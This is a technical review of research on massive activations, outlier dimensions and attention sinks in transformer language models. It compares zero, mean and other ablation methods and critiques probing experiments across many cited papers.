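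*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the mixing account to both kinds of outlier. In its theory, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. The second claim is plausible because, in the RMSNorm example, normalization makes a spike token's content 230 times weaker, so very little of it can reach other tokens, however strongly they attend to it.

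An intervention in the same paper supports this division. With massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector was enough to restore the sinks. Without its spike, the first token has an ordinary value vector, which heads that attend to it would add to their output. Once that vector is removed, heads can again attend to the token without adding its content. On this reading, the spike matters to the sink mainly because it keeps the token's content out of the heads' output.

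In the middle layers of many language models, a text's hidden states concentrate along a few directions, a pattern researchers call the compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect this compression to massive activations. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues' summary of the theory, massive activations drive it by making one direction dominate.

If the hidden states of a 1,000-token text include one spike token of norm 2,968 and 999 ordinary tokens of norm 12.8, the squared entries of the matrix they form sum to about 8.97 million. The spike token contributes 8.81 million of that, so one direction accounts for at least 98% of the total. A measure of diversity over the whole matrix will therefore indicate severe compression, even if the other 999 tokens are as diverse as they were in the layer before. Only a calculation that leaves out the spike token can show whether the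 model has compressed the text itself.

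## Ablation experiments: removing a component against fixing it at its average

If a model relies on a constant, removing the constant should damage the model. In an ablation experiment, researchers overwrite a component's value, run the model on text and measure how much worse its predictions become. The interpretation of the damage depends on the replacement value, which was zero in the first well-known experiment on outliers.

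### Zeroing outlier dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, worked mainly with BERT and its relatives, whose layers end with a LayerNorm. At coordinate $j$ this last step computes

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\hat{x}_j + \beta_j$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalized input and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned numbers. They looked for coordinates at which both numbers lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has 768 coordinates, and only 308 and 381 met this test. They then set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero at these two coordinates in all 12 layers, so that each layer output a zero there for every token.

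BERT is trained to fill in masked words. Zeroing just 48 parameters raised its loss on this task from 2.30 to 4.53, and zeroing 48 parameters in RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Zeroing randomly chosen coordinates instead left the losses at 2.31 and 2.00. With the 48 parameters zeroed, RoBERTa filled the gap in "comedy, [masked], and horror" with "dinner" and also garbled unmasked words.

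Parameter size doesn't explain all of this. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest scaling factors anywhere in BERT-base, along with their biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases and their scaling factors raised it to 3.42. They conclude that the outliers matter so much because they recur at the same coordinate in layer after layer.

They also fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and then zeroed the outliers. Zeroing coordinate 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on a sentence-similarity task and by 2.2 on a grammatical-acceptability task. For coordinate 381, the losses were 4.4 and 22.2. This pattern could arise even if each coordinate held only a constant, because fine-tuning gives each task its own weights, and deleting the same constant then shifts the computation by a different amount in each task. The results therefore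 don't show that one coordinate holds knowledge of similarity and the other knowledge of grammar.

Zeroing both outliers *before* fine-tuning lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task, whereas zeroing them afterwards had lowered scores by up to 44.1. Four passes over the training data were enough for the rest of the network to compensate. This suggests that whatever the two coordinates held was replaceable, but the evidence is weak because, as Kovaleva and colleagues point out, even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

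Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates in up to 95% of the tokens they examined, so these coordinates probably have a large constant part. We can't tell from their experiment whether removing that part caused the damage, because they always set both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero. Setting only $\gamma$ to zero would have fixed each coordinate at $\beta$ and removed only its variation.

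### A constant plus a variation

Let $c(x)$ be a component's value on text $x$. We can always write it as

$$c(x) = m + d(x), \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[c(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[d(x)] = 0$$

Zero ablation replaces $c(x)$ with 0 and removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with $m$ and removes only $d(x)$. If $L$ is the intact model's average loss, and $L_0$ and $L_m$ are the losses after the two ablations, then

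$$L_0 - L = (L_m - L) + (L_0 - L_m)$$

The first bracket is the cost of losing the variation. The second is the constant's share, the further cost of losing the constant once the variation is gone. (Removing the two parts in the other order could give a different split, because the network is not linear.)

Only $d(x)$ can carry information about the text, since $m$ is the same for every text. So only the first bracket relates to content, but zero ablation measures the sum of both brackets.

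The result of zero ablation also depends on how we describe the network. Suppose a component adds its output to the residual stream, and we move the average $m$ out of the component into a bias added right after it. The component now outputs $d(x)$, the bias supplies $m$, and the network makes the same predictions on every text. But zeroing the component now removes only the variation, so the damage may be far smaller. Mean ablation gives the same result under both descriptions. The component carries the same information about the text in both cases, so any extra damage in the original version can't measure that information.

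For massive activations, the constant is much larger than the variation around it. The mean squared change in $c$ is $m^2 + \sigma^2$ under zero ablation and $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $d(x)$. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, so these changes are about 6,557,000 and 19,900. The constant accounts for 99.7% of the change under zero ablation.

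The usual reason for considering zero ablation harsher than mean ablation is that it can also harm parts of the network that had no use for the removed component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components share one residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training. In that paper's experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

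In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two spikes make its other 4,094 coordinates about 230 times smaller after RMSNorm. Zeroing the spikes removes this effect, so the next block receives those coordinates about 230 times larger than usual. Fixing the spikes at their average leaves the block's input almost unchanged.

### Massive activations at zero and at their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran both ablations on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A model that guesses evenly among $N$ tokens has a perplexity of $N$.

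In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing two activations raised perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 4.88 to 5,729. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 71.94% to 37.50%, roughly what random guessing would give. Fixing the two activations at their averages over 100 other texts instead left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.92%. Zeroing them increased the loss by about 7.1, and practically all of that increase came from removing their average value. As a control, zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not reduce performance.

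The variation may be harmless because most of it never reaches the next block. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation is 5.5% of the mean for both the largest and second-largest massive activations. The theory predicts equal percentages because the spikes should keep a fixed ratio to each other. If they do rise and fall together, RMSNorm divides out the change in scale and outputs nearly the same two values for every text.

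The earlier test covered only two models from one family, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it on 18 models and found massive activations in 17. They calculated separate averages for first tokens and later ones because the values at these positions differ greatly in scale. The table gives some of their WikiText perplexities, measured with a start token before each text.

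| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed | Fixed at their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
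| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

Six of the 17 models collapsed under zero ablation. Three more ended up with perplexities between 100 and 200, and in the other eight perplexity rose by at most 11%. The damage varied by more than twenty orders of magnitude between models. Mean ablation, which removes a component's variation but keeps its average, left WikiText perplexity unchanged to two decimals in 16 models and raised it from 6.88 to 6.90 in Gemma-3-4B.

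The largest perplexities also can't be measures of lost information. A model with no information about the text could still give every token the same probability, which for Mistral's vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 33,000. The actual figure is 26 million, so zeroing made the model confidently wrong. The exact size of such a number doesn't mean much either. Sun, Chen and colleagues got an infinite perplexity for LLaMA2-7B, while Owen and colleagues got 8,977.

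Owen and colleagues conclude that massive activations matter in some models and not in others. They found nothing that clearly separates the two groups, only a weak tendency for zeroing the activations to do more damage when they rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly. But a model that shows little damage may still need them, because the experiment zeroed them only where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps across the middle layers, so later blocks may have restored them.

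Mean ablation is usually harmless, but it slightly hurt two Gemma-3 models. Without a start token, fixing the massive activations at their averages raised WikiText perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00 in Gemma-3-4B and from 14.35 to 14.91 in Gemma-3-12B. The variation in these activations may matter to how the two models function. Another possible explanation is that their massive activations also occur on words such as "polished" and "cold", so a single average for all later tokens may fit none of these positions well. That explanation is uncertain too, because Falcon-7B has the same scattered pattern and was hardly affected.

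Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a stronger version of the test on vision transformers with registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Their inventors thought that registers collect information about the image as a whole. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every coordinate of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images, which removes anything a register could hold about a particular image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest of four models and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. For classification, at least, the registers work as constants, though other tasks might still depend on their variation.

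### Removing tokens and replacing them

Ablation can also remove part of the input. Gemma models normally receive a start token before the text. This token is identical for every text, so it has zero mutual information with the text and cannot carry any of its content. When Owen and colleagues left it out, the WikiText perplexity of Gemma-7B rose from 6.40 to 311 million, and that of Gemma-2-9B rose from 6.38 to 122.60. The massive activations also disappeared from both models.

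Ordinary first words can matter in the same way. A model that processes a long stream of text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and it can save memory by discarding all but the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this on LLaMA2-13B with room for 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose to 5,158 once the first tokens had dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 prevented this increase. *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, from the same group at MIT HAN Lab, reports that the method works on streams of more than four million tokens.

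To test whether the opening words matter because they introduce the topic, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. The model still attended heavily to these positions, as Weights & Biases' *Sinks Are All You Need* also reports, and its predictions were nearly as good as with the original words. So the model needs some tokens at the start but makes little use of their content.

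Line breaks are not quite a neutral replacement, because the first line break in a text can carry massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. But almost any token becomes a spike token in that model when it comes first in the text, so other replacements would probably have worked too.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the sink token, which is the same for every text, to stay stable on long streams, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens.

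### Single weights and whole heads

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single parameter, which the paper calls a super weight, can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, removing 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

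A super weight can't contain the knowledge that the model loses when the weight is removed. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, while a thousandfold rise in perplexity adds about 10 bits of loss on every token the model predicts. After two tokens the added loss is more than the weight could have stored, so the damage must come from how the rest of the network uses the weight.

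Yu and colleagues trace the effect of removing a super weight to massive activations. Super weights are in the output matrix of an early feed-forward block, and they produce the massive activation that later layers carry forward. Removing a super weight therefore indirectly removes the massive activation. The two findings overlap, so they should not count as separate evidence that tiny parts of a network store a lot of information.

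A weight has the same value for every text, so mean ablation of the weight would do nothing. The decomposition applies to the weight's contribution, $w\,a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation it multiplies. Setting $w$ to zero removes the whole contribution, while replacing the contribution with $w\,\mathbb{E}[a(x)]$ removes only its variation across texts.

Magnitude alone doesn't identify super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that these weights are critical in two open OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. In two other models, removing the weights with the largest magnitudes had no effect on any of three measures. The paper attributes the difference between models to where activation outliers arise in each model family.

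Zeroing is a more suitable test for attention heads, where it can check whether a head is inactive. A head that performs no-op attention already has an output close to zero, so setting it to exactly zero should change little. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They scored every head on every input, zeroed the heads that looked inactive and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

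The obvious score for choosing which heads to zero is the share of attention that a head gives the first token. Selecting heads by this score allowed 4.61% of them to be zeroed on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Choosing the best of eleven other scores separately for each model raised this to 12.18%, which is somewhat higher than any single score would give. For most models, the best score was the size of the head's output compared with other heads in the same layer. The proportion of a model's heads that show a sink is thus a poor estimate of the proportion that do nothing.

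The gap was largest in the OLMo-2 models. In OLMo-2-7B, first-token attention identified 0.42% of heads and the best alternative identified 8.34%. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in that model. The two findings are consistent if massive activations keep the first token's content out of a head's output, because without them a head that attends to the first token still adds something to the hidden state. But OLMo-2 is only one model family, and it differs from the others in more than its activations.

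Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each input, so the 12% is not a fixed set of useless heads that one could delete. They zeroed a head only when its output was already small, which left its control signal largely intact.

The method could also miss heads that contribute only a constant, since zeroing such a head may hurt performance even though the head carries no content. So 12% may underestimate the share of heads that add nothing specific to the text. The estimate could also be too high, because a multiple-choice test depends only on the prediction at the last position and can miss heads that matter elsewhere.

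### Equal damage from different causes

A large rise in loss doesn't show which mechanism has failed. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li Hengyu overwrote the three coordinates with the most extreme values in each of three models, at every point between layers. Loss rose from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1. Overwriting three random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18.

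In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink disappeared. Average attention to the start token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while attention from each token to itself and to the token before it hardly changed. The freed attention spread out instead of moving to a new sink. The average entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, comparable to going from even attention over about 4 tokens to about 47.

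In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, a small open model, loss also rose steeply, but the sink survived. In Pythia, attention to the start token increased from 0.640 to 0.713. The damage to these two models was therefore not caused by losing the sink. Someone who measured only the loss would have wrongly concluded that the coordinates have the same function in all three models.

We can't compare these results directly with the mean ablations above. Li Hengyu describes setting the coordinates "either to zero or to their per-layer median" and does not state which option produced the published figures. If the median was over all tokens, the choice makes little difference. The texts were 128 tokens long, and a spike on one or two tokens hardly affects a median, so both options delete the first token's constant. An average over all tokens would also lose it, since a coordinate that is 2,557 on the first of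 4,096 tokens and near zero on the rest averages about 0.6. The clamp probably removed the constant. A median over first tokens alone would have kept it, but then Llama-3-8B should have been nearly unharmed, judging by the results for other Llama models.

The intervention also covered the three coordinates on every token and in every layer, so it removed any ordinary variation they had away from the start. Li Hengyu notes that this is a stronger intervention than the pointwise edits of Sun, Chen and colleagues, and that the sample was only eight sequences. The change in Llama-3-8B's sink is still large enough to be convincing, but smaller changes, such as the one from 0.640 to 0.713, are less reliable.

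The difference in method matters most for GPT-2. When Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, perplexity rose from 30.42 to 30.57, an increase in loss of about 0.005. Under the stronger clamp, loss rose by at least 4.5. Later blocks may restore the massive activations after a single zeroing but be unable to do so when the clamp is applied at every layer. Alternatively, the damage may come from clamping the same coordinates at other tokens, where they may do something else. Overwriting only the first token's values, but in every layer, would distinguish the two explanations. So far, the evidence that GPT-2 depends on its massive activations comes from an experiment that also removed other activations.

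### Limits of mean ablation and the alternatives

Mean ablation sets a component to its average size but leaves its location unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, the second pair of massive activations appears on the first full stop or line break. The experimenters located that token in each text and wrote the average there, so the position of the activations still marked where the first sentence or line ended. In a text of 4,096 tokens, this position can convey at most 12 bits. In other models, the location depends more on the words. LLaMA2-70B, for instance, has massive activations on some number tokens only when they occur in dates and years. Ruling out that a model uses such information would require moving the massive activation to a different token.

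Average perplexity can also hide a component's rare uses. Suppose a component matters for one token in 10,000, and fixing it at its average raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, and perplexity rises from 4.88 to 4.882, which still rounds to 4.88. The choice of corpus matters for the same reason. Zeroing the massive activations of Gemma-3-1B raised perplexity by 4% on WikiText and by 27% on books.

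Mean ablation can damage a model even when the component carries no content. For example, a head might put 97% of its attention on the sink for nine tokens out of ten, and 2% for the tenth, where the head has something to add. The average is 87.5%. If we fix the sink's weight at that average, the head passes on 12.5% of its signal everywhere, which is about four times the right amount on most tokens and about an eighth of the right amount on the tokens that need it. The model gets worse because it has lost the signal that controls how much the head contributes.

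A component's average output can also be a value it never produces. If the output is always +10 or −10, replacing it with the average of 0 may disturb later layers as much as any other unfamiliar input. Other replacement values avoid some of these problems, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines and compares the main ones.

| Ablation | What replaces $c(x)$ | Average squared change in $c$ |
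|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $m^2 + \sigma^2$ |
| Mean | The average, $m$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | The value from an unrelated text, $c(x')$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | At least $\sigma^2$ |
| Counterfactual | The value from a matched text | Depends on the match |

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a different text. This keeps the constant part and the typical amount of variation, and breaks only the connection with the current input. The squared change is twice as large as under mean ablation because the component now supplies misleading variation instead of none, so some of the damage comes from wrong information rather than missing information.

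Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least harm:

$$L_{\text{opt}} = \min_a\, L(c \to a) \;\le\; \min(L_0, L_m)$$

The inequality holds if the search finds the true minimum and all three methods fix the component at the same positions, because zero and the average are both constants the search could have chosen. If the best constant restores the original loss, the task doesn't require the component's output to vary; if the loss stays higher, the variation matters. The method could clarify the mild exceptions among the Gemma-3 models, where mean ablation alone can't show whether the damage comes from losing useful variation or from a badly chosen average. It can't separate content from control signals, because both vary.

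Li and Janson never ablate the first position, even in their version of zero ablation, because a component's value there doesn't depend on the input and so carries no information about it. Their zero ablation therefore leaves the first token's massive activations intact, and would look far less destructive than zero ablation at every position. "Zero ablation" may thus mean removing quite different things in different papers.

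Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a text that differs from the original in a chosen respect. If the two texts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the ablated model then uses the wrong verb form for the original subject, the component carries grammatical number and the model uses it. The other ablations don't link the damage to a particular property of the text.

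## Probing experiments: when outliers do carry task information

The best evidence that some outliers carry content comes from models fine-tuned to classify sentences. Rudman and colleagues kept only one outlier coordinate of a fine-tuned GPT-2's output and could still classify sentences nearly as well as the whole model did. A coordinate with the same value for every input could not distinguish the classes, so this one must carry task information.

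### One threshold on one dimension

The experiments used eight small models: BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia. Each model was fine-tuned on five yes-or-no tasks from GLUE: whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing. All experiments used four random seeds.

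A fine-tuned model turns its input into one vector, the sentence embedding, and a classifier computes the answer from it. Rudman and colleagues kept only the coordinate with the highest variance, $x_\rho$, and found its average $\mu_\rho$ over 500 training examples. Their rule answers "yes" if

$$x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \epsilon$$

and "no" otherwise. They tried 201 values of $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50, with the inequality in either direction, kept whichever rule did best on training data and scored it on validation data.

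On QNLI, GPT-2 scored 87.80% with its full embedding and 85.90% with the single coordinate. The average relative loss over the five tasks was 2.85% for GPT-2, 6.12% for ALBERT and 7.48% for Pythia-160M, but 16.33% for BERT and 19.23% for RoBERTa.

These percentages understate the loss, because a classifier that ignores its input can also score well. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.38%. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) damaged a BERT model so badly that it apparently gave every input the same answer, and we can use its scores to estimate this rate for the other tasks. The table shows how much of each model's gain over a constant answer remains in one coordinate.

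| Task | Constant answer | GPT-2, full / one coordinate | Gain kept | BERT, full / one coordinate | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 91.77 / 91.69 | 99.8% | 91.86 / 77.58 | 65% |
| QNLI | 49.9% | 87.80 / 85.90 | 95% | 90.11 / 69.69 | 49% |
| RTE | 52.7% | 61.64 / 59.74 | 79% | 61.01 / 55.60 | 35% |
| MRPC | 68.4% | 78.92 / 74.08 | 54% | 84.80 / 76.04 | 47% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 89.38 / 86.91 | 91% | 90.13 / 68.27 | 19% |

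On average, GPT-2's coordinate keeps 84% of the gain and BERT's keeps 43%. So the finding holds up for GPT-2, but it is weaker than a loss of 2.85% makes it look. Pythia-410M, which Rudman and colleagues also count as a success, matched its full QNLI score with one coordinate but scored below a constant answer on RTE and MRPC. All ten of its scores are multiples of 1/128, within rounding, so they may come from a small test sample.

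Rudman and colleagues then tried classifying with each coordinate on its own. In most models and tasks, classification was better with higher-variance coordinates, but the highest-variance one was often not the best. In BERT, using it lost 22.66% on QNLI, while using the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance lost only 0.56%. Part of the correlation may come from the threshold search, because the thresholds are 0.5 apart. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2, only the threshold at the mean splits the sentences at all evenly.

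### Did fine-tuning write the labels there?

GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues ran the threshold test only on fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether these dimensions already held the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning seems to have put much of the label information in the outlier dimensions, since the variance of the top one, averaged over tasks, rose from 619 to 3,512 in GPT-2 and from 0.10 to 4.87 in BERT.

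Writing a label into a coordinate increases its variance. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that the coordinate averages $+\Delta$ in one class and $-\Delta$ in the other, and that it varies normally around these averages with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_\rho) = \sigma^2 + \Delta^2, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-2's 91.69% on SST-2 corresponds to $\Delta/\sigma \approx 1.38$, so the label would account for about two thirds of the coordinate's variance. Coordinates that separate the classes well therefore tend to have high variance *because* they separate the classes. We would expect some correlation between variance and accuracy even if fine-tuning had chosen coordinates at random.

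GPT-2 reused coordinates that were already large, possibly because a large scale factor turns a small change in earlier weights into a large change in the coordinate's value, making it easy to separate two classes there. The coordinate need not have held any information about sentiment beforehand. The BERT experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues also suggests this, since zeroing two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9 points.

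Pythia-160M fits this account less well. The variance of its top outlier dimension fell from 32.7 to 9.9 during fine-tuning, yet a single coordinate still reached 86.64% on SST-2. Fine-tuning may have removed other variation while adding information about the label. Running the same threshold test on the pre-trained models would show how much of that information was present before fine-tuning.

### Decodable information and used information

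Rudman and colleagues also conclude that the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". The threshold test can't establish this, because the classifier computes a weighted sum of all the dimensions and may give the outlier little weight if others also predict the label. They could have checked by fixing the outlier dimension at its average value and counting how many answers changed.

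*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model's logits reveal the correct label but its answer doesn't depend on it. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model give class 0 a logit of 0 and class 1 a logit of $Z-2$. The logit for class 1 is −2 when $Z=0$ and −1 when $Z=1$, so it identifies the label perfectly. But both values are below 0, so the model always answers class 0.

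Trained models do something similar. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the reverse, in vision transformers that count objects. Replacing the activations of certain middle-layer tokens changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer had any effect.

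A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. This is a particular risk with outliers, because several studies link them to word frequency. Even an outlier that tracked only word frequency would let a probe tell "the" from most nouns.

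### Why mean ablation gives a different answer

Rudman's result is compatible with the finding that fixing massive activations at their average usually does no harm, because the two experiments concern different activations. GPT-2's first token can attend only to itself, so its activations can't contain the sentiment of the text that follows. Classifiers built on models like GPT-2 normally take the sentence embedding from the last token, which has attended to the whole text.

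A single coordinate could hold a massive activation on the first token and a class label on the last. Fixing the first-token value at its average would remove almost no information, but fixing the last-token value at $\mu_\rho$ would make the threshold rule give the same answer for every sentence.

### The weights that fine-tuning changes most

Zhang and colleagues use "outlier dimension" for something else again, a single weight that fine-tuning changes by an unusual amount. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, saved the weights after every pass through the data, and found the main directions in which the weights of each layer had moved. Then they started again from the pre-trained model and allowed each layer to move only along those directions:

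$$\theta = \theta_0 + V z$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds a layer's pre-trained weights, the columns of $V$ are the directions, and $z$ contains only 32 adjustable numbers for most tasks. BERT averaged 81.21 on eight tasks this way, 82.13 with ordinary fine-tuning, and 72.54 with random directions.

A few entries of the weight change $Vz$ were far larger than the rest. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the weights whose change was at least three standard deviations from the average, about 0.3% of the encoder's weights. BERT's accuracy fell to 50.92% on SST-2 and to exactly the majority-class rate on MRPC, while zeroing the same number of random weights made little difference. They concluded that the outlier weights are crucial for applying task-specific knowledge.

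Their own baseline suggests otherwise. When they froze the encoder and trained only the parts around it, BERT scored 88.81% on SST-2. This was far better than its score with the outlier weights zeroed, even though the frozen encoder had no task-specific changes. The zeroing must therefore have destroyed something BERT learned in pre-training. Resetting those weights to their pre-trained values would have removed only what fine-tuning added.

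The random weights are a poor control as well. Zhang and colleagues list the locations of the top ten outliers in each layer, 120 in total, and 40 of them are LayerNorm parameters, which make up about 0.04% of a layer's weights. A random selection would include very few LayerNorm parameters, and Kovaleva and colleagues had already shown that zeroing 48 of them can severely degrade BERT's performance.

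Other ways of searching for task-specific components also tend to select outliers. *Less is MoE* (2026) uses grade-school math problems to rank units in the feed-forward blocks of Qwen1.5-MoE by Fisher score, an estimate of how sensitive the loss is to a parameter. The top twelve were extreme activation outliers, although well below the scale of massive activations. But the score grows with the square of the activation, so a unit with a large activation can rank highly even if that activation is the same on every problem.

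### Word frequency, between content and a constant

Some outliers encode information learned from text about which words are common. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions, and no model had massive activations in its last layer.

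In Pythia-12B, zeroing the 36 outlier dimensions reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing 36 random dimensions had almost no effect, but this comparison shows little because random dimensions hold much smaller values. The change in which tokens the model predicted is more informative. Zeroing the outlier dimensions raised the number of different tokens predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead zeroed every dimension except those 36, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, most often "the".

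They then separated the two contributions to a token's logit. With $U$ for the output matrix, $h$ for the last hidden state and $O$ for the set of outlier dimensions, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\sum_{j\in O} U_{tj}h_j + \sum_{j\notin O} U_{tj}h_j$$

When Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when the model predicts "the" itself. That multiplies the odds of "the" by almost 150. The remaining 5,084 dimensions have to outweigh this increase whenever a rarer word fits.

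Bayes' rule describes the same division of labor:

$$\log p(t \mid c) = \log p(t) + \log \frac{p(c \mid t)}{p(c)}$$

The first term on the right measures how common token $t$ is in general, and the second measures how well it fits context $c$. A constant push toward common words approximates the first term. Like any constant, it isn't content in the sense used here.

The values aren't strictly constant, however. In Pythia-12B, several outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the predicted token. Macocco and colleagues only set dimensions to zero, so we don't know how much of the lost accuracy comes from losing this variation. The account also fits only five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions hardly affected accuracy, and in Stable-12B it made the predictions less varied.

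Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a different link to frequency in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*. They report that outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how often a token occurred in the pre-training data. The frequency is that of the token the model is reading, so the value differs from word to word and carries information about the text. The same values also correlate with a pattern in which heads attend to BERT's special classification tokens.

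The outlier is a control signal if the model uses frequency only to regulate how much a head attends to such a token, but it is closer to content if later layers use it to tell rare words from common ones. Correlations can't show which is true. The two studies also report conflicting effects of removing outliers, since Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted common words more often without them. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different models and definitions may explain the conflict.

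### Massive values in queries and keys

*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about current models. The researchers examined the query and key vectors inside attention heads and called a coordinate massive if its size, taken over the whole text, exceeded five times the average for that head. The value vectors showed no such pattern of massive coordinates. The researchers replaced the massive values only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the answer.

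In Llama3-8B, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 76.9% to 4.0%, and the model could no longer find a password hidden in a longer text. Accuracy fell less on questions about facts from training, such as whether a city is in a given country, where it went from 99.4% to 88.2%. Jin and colleagues infer that massive values matter mainly for using information in the prompt, and much less for recalling stored knowledge.

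One of their results casts doubt on this. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Llama3-8B fell from 95.4% to 11.0% and Gemma2-9B from 94.7% to 1.8%. A model that had lost all information about the review but still answered would score about 50%. Llama3-8B's text also became highly repetitive, with a diversity score near 0.1 instead of 0.9. The models had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the score is weak evidence of what they understood.

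The control doesn't rule out general damage either. Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest values with the average, which barely changes a query's product with a key. A fair control would disturb ordinary coordinates until the attention scores changed as much as they did in the main experiment. One version of the intervention does use a mean, but it is taken over the entire query or key tensor, so each coordinate loses its own constant as well as its variation.

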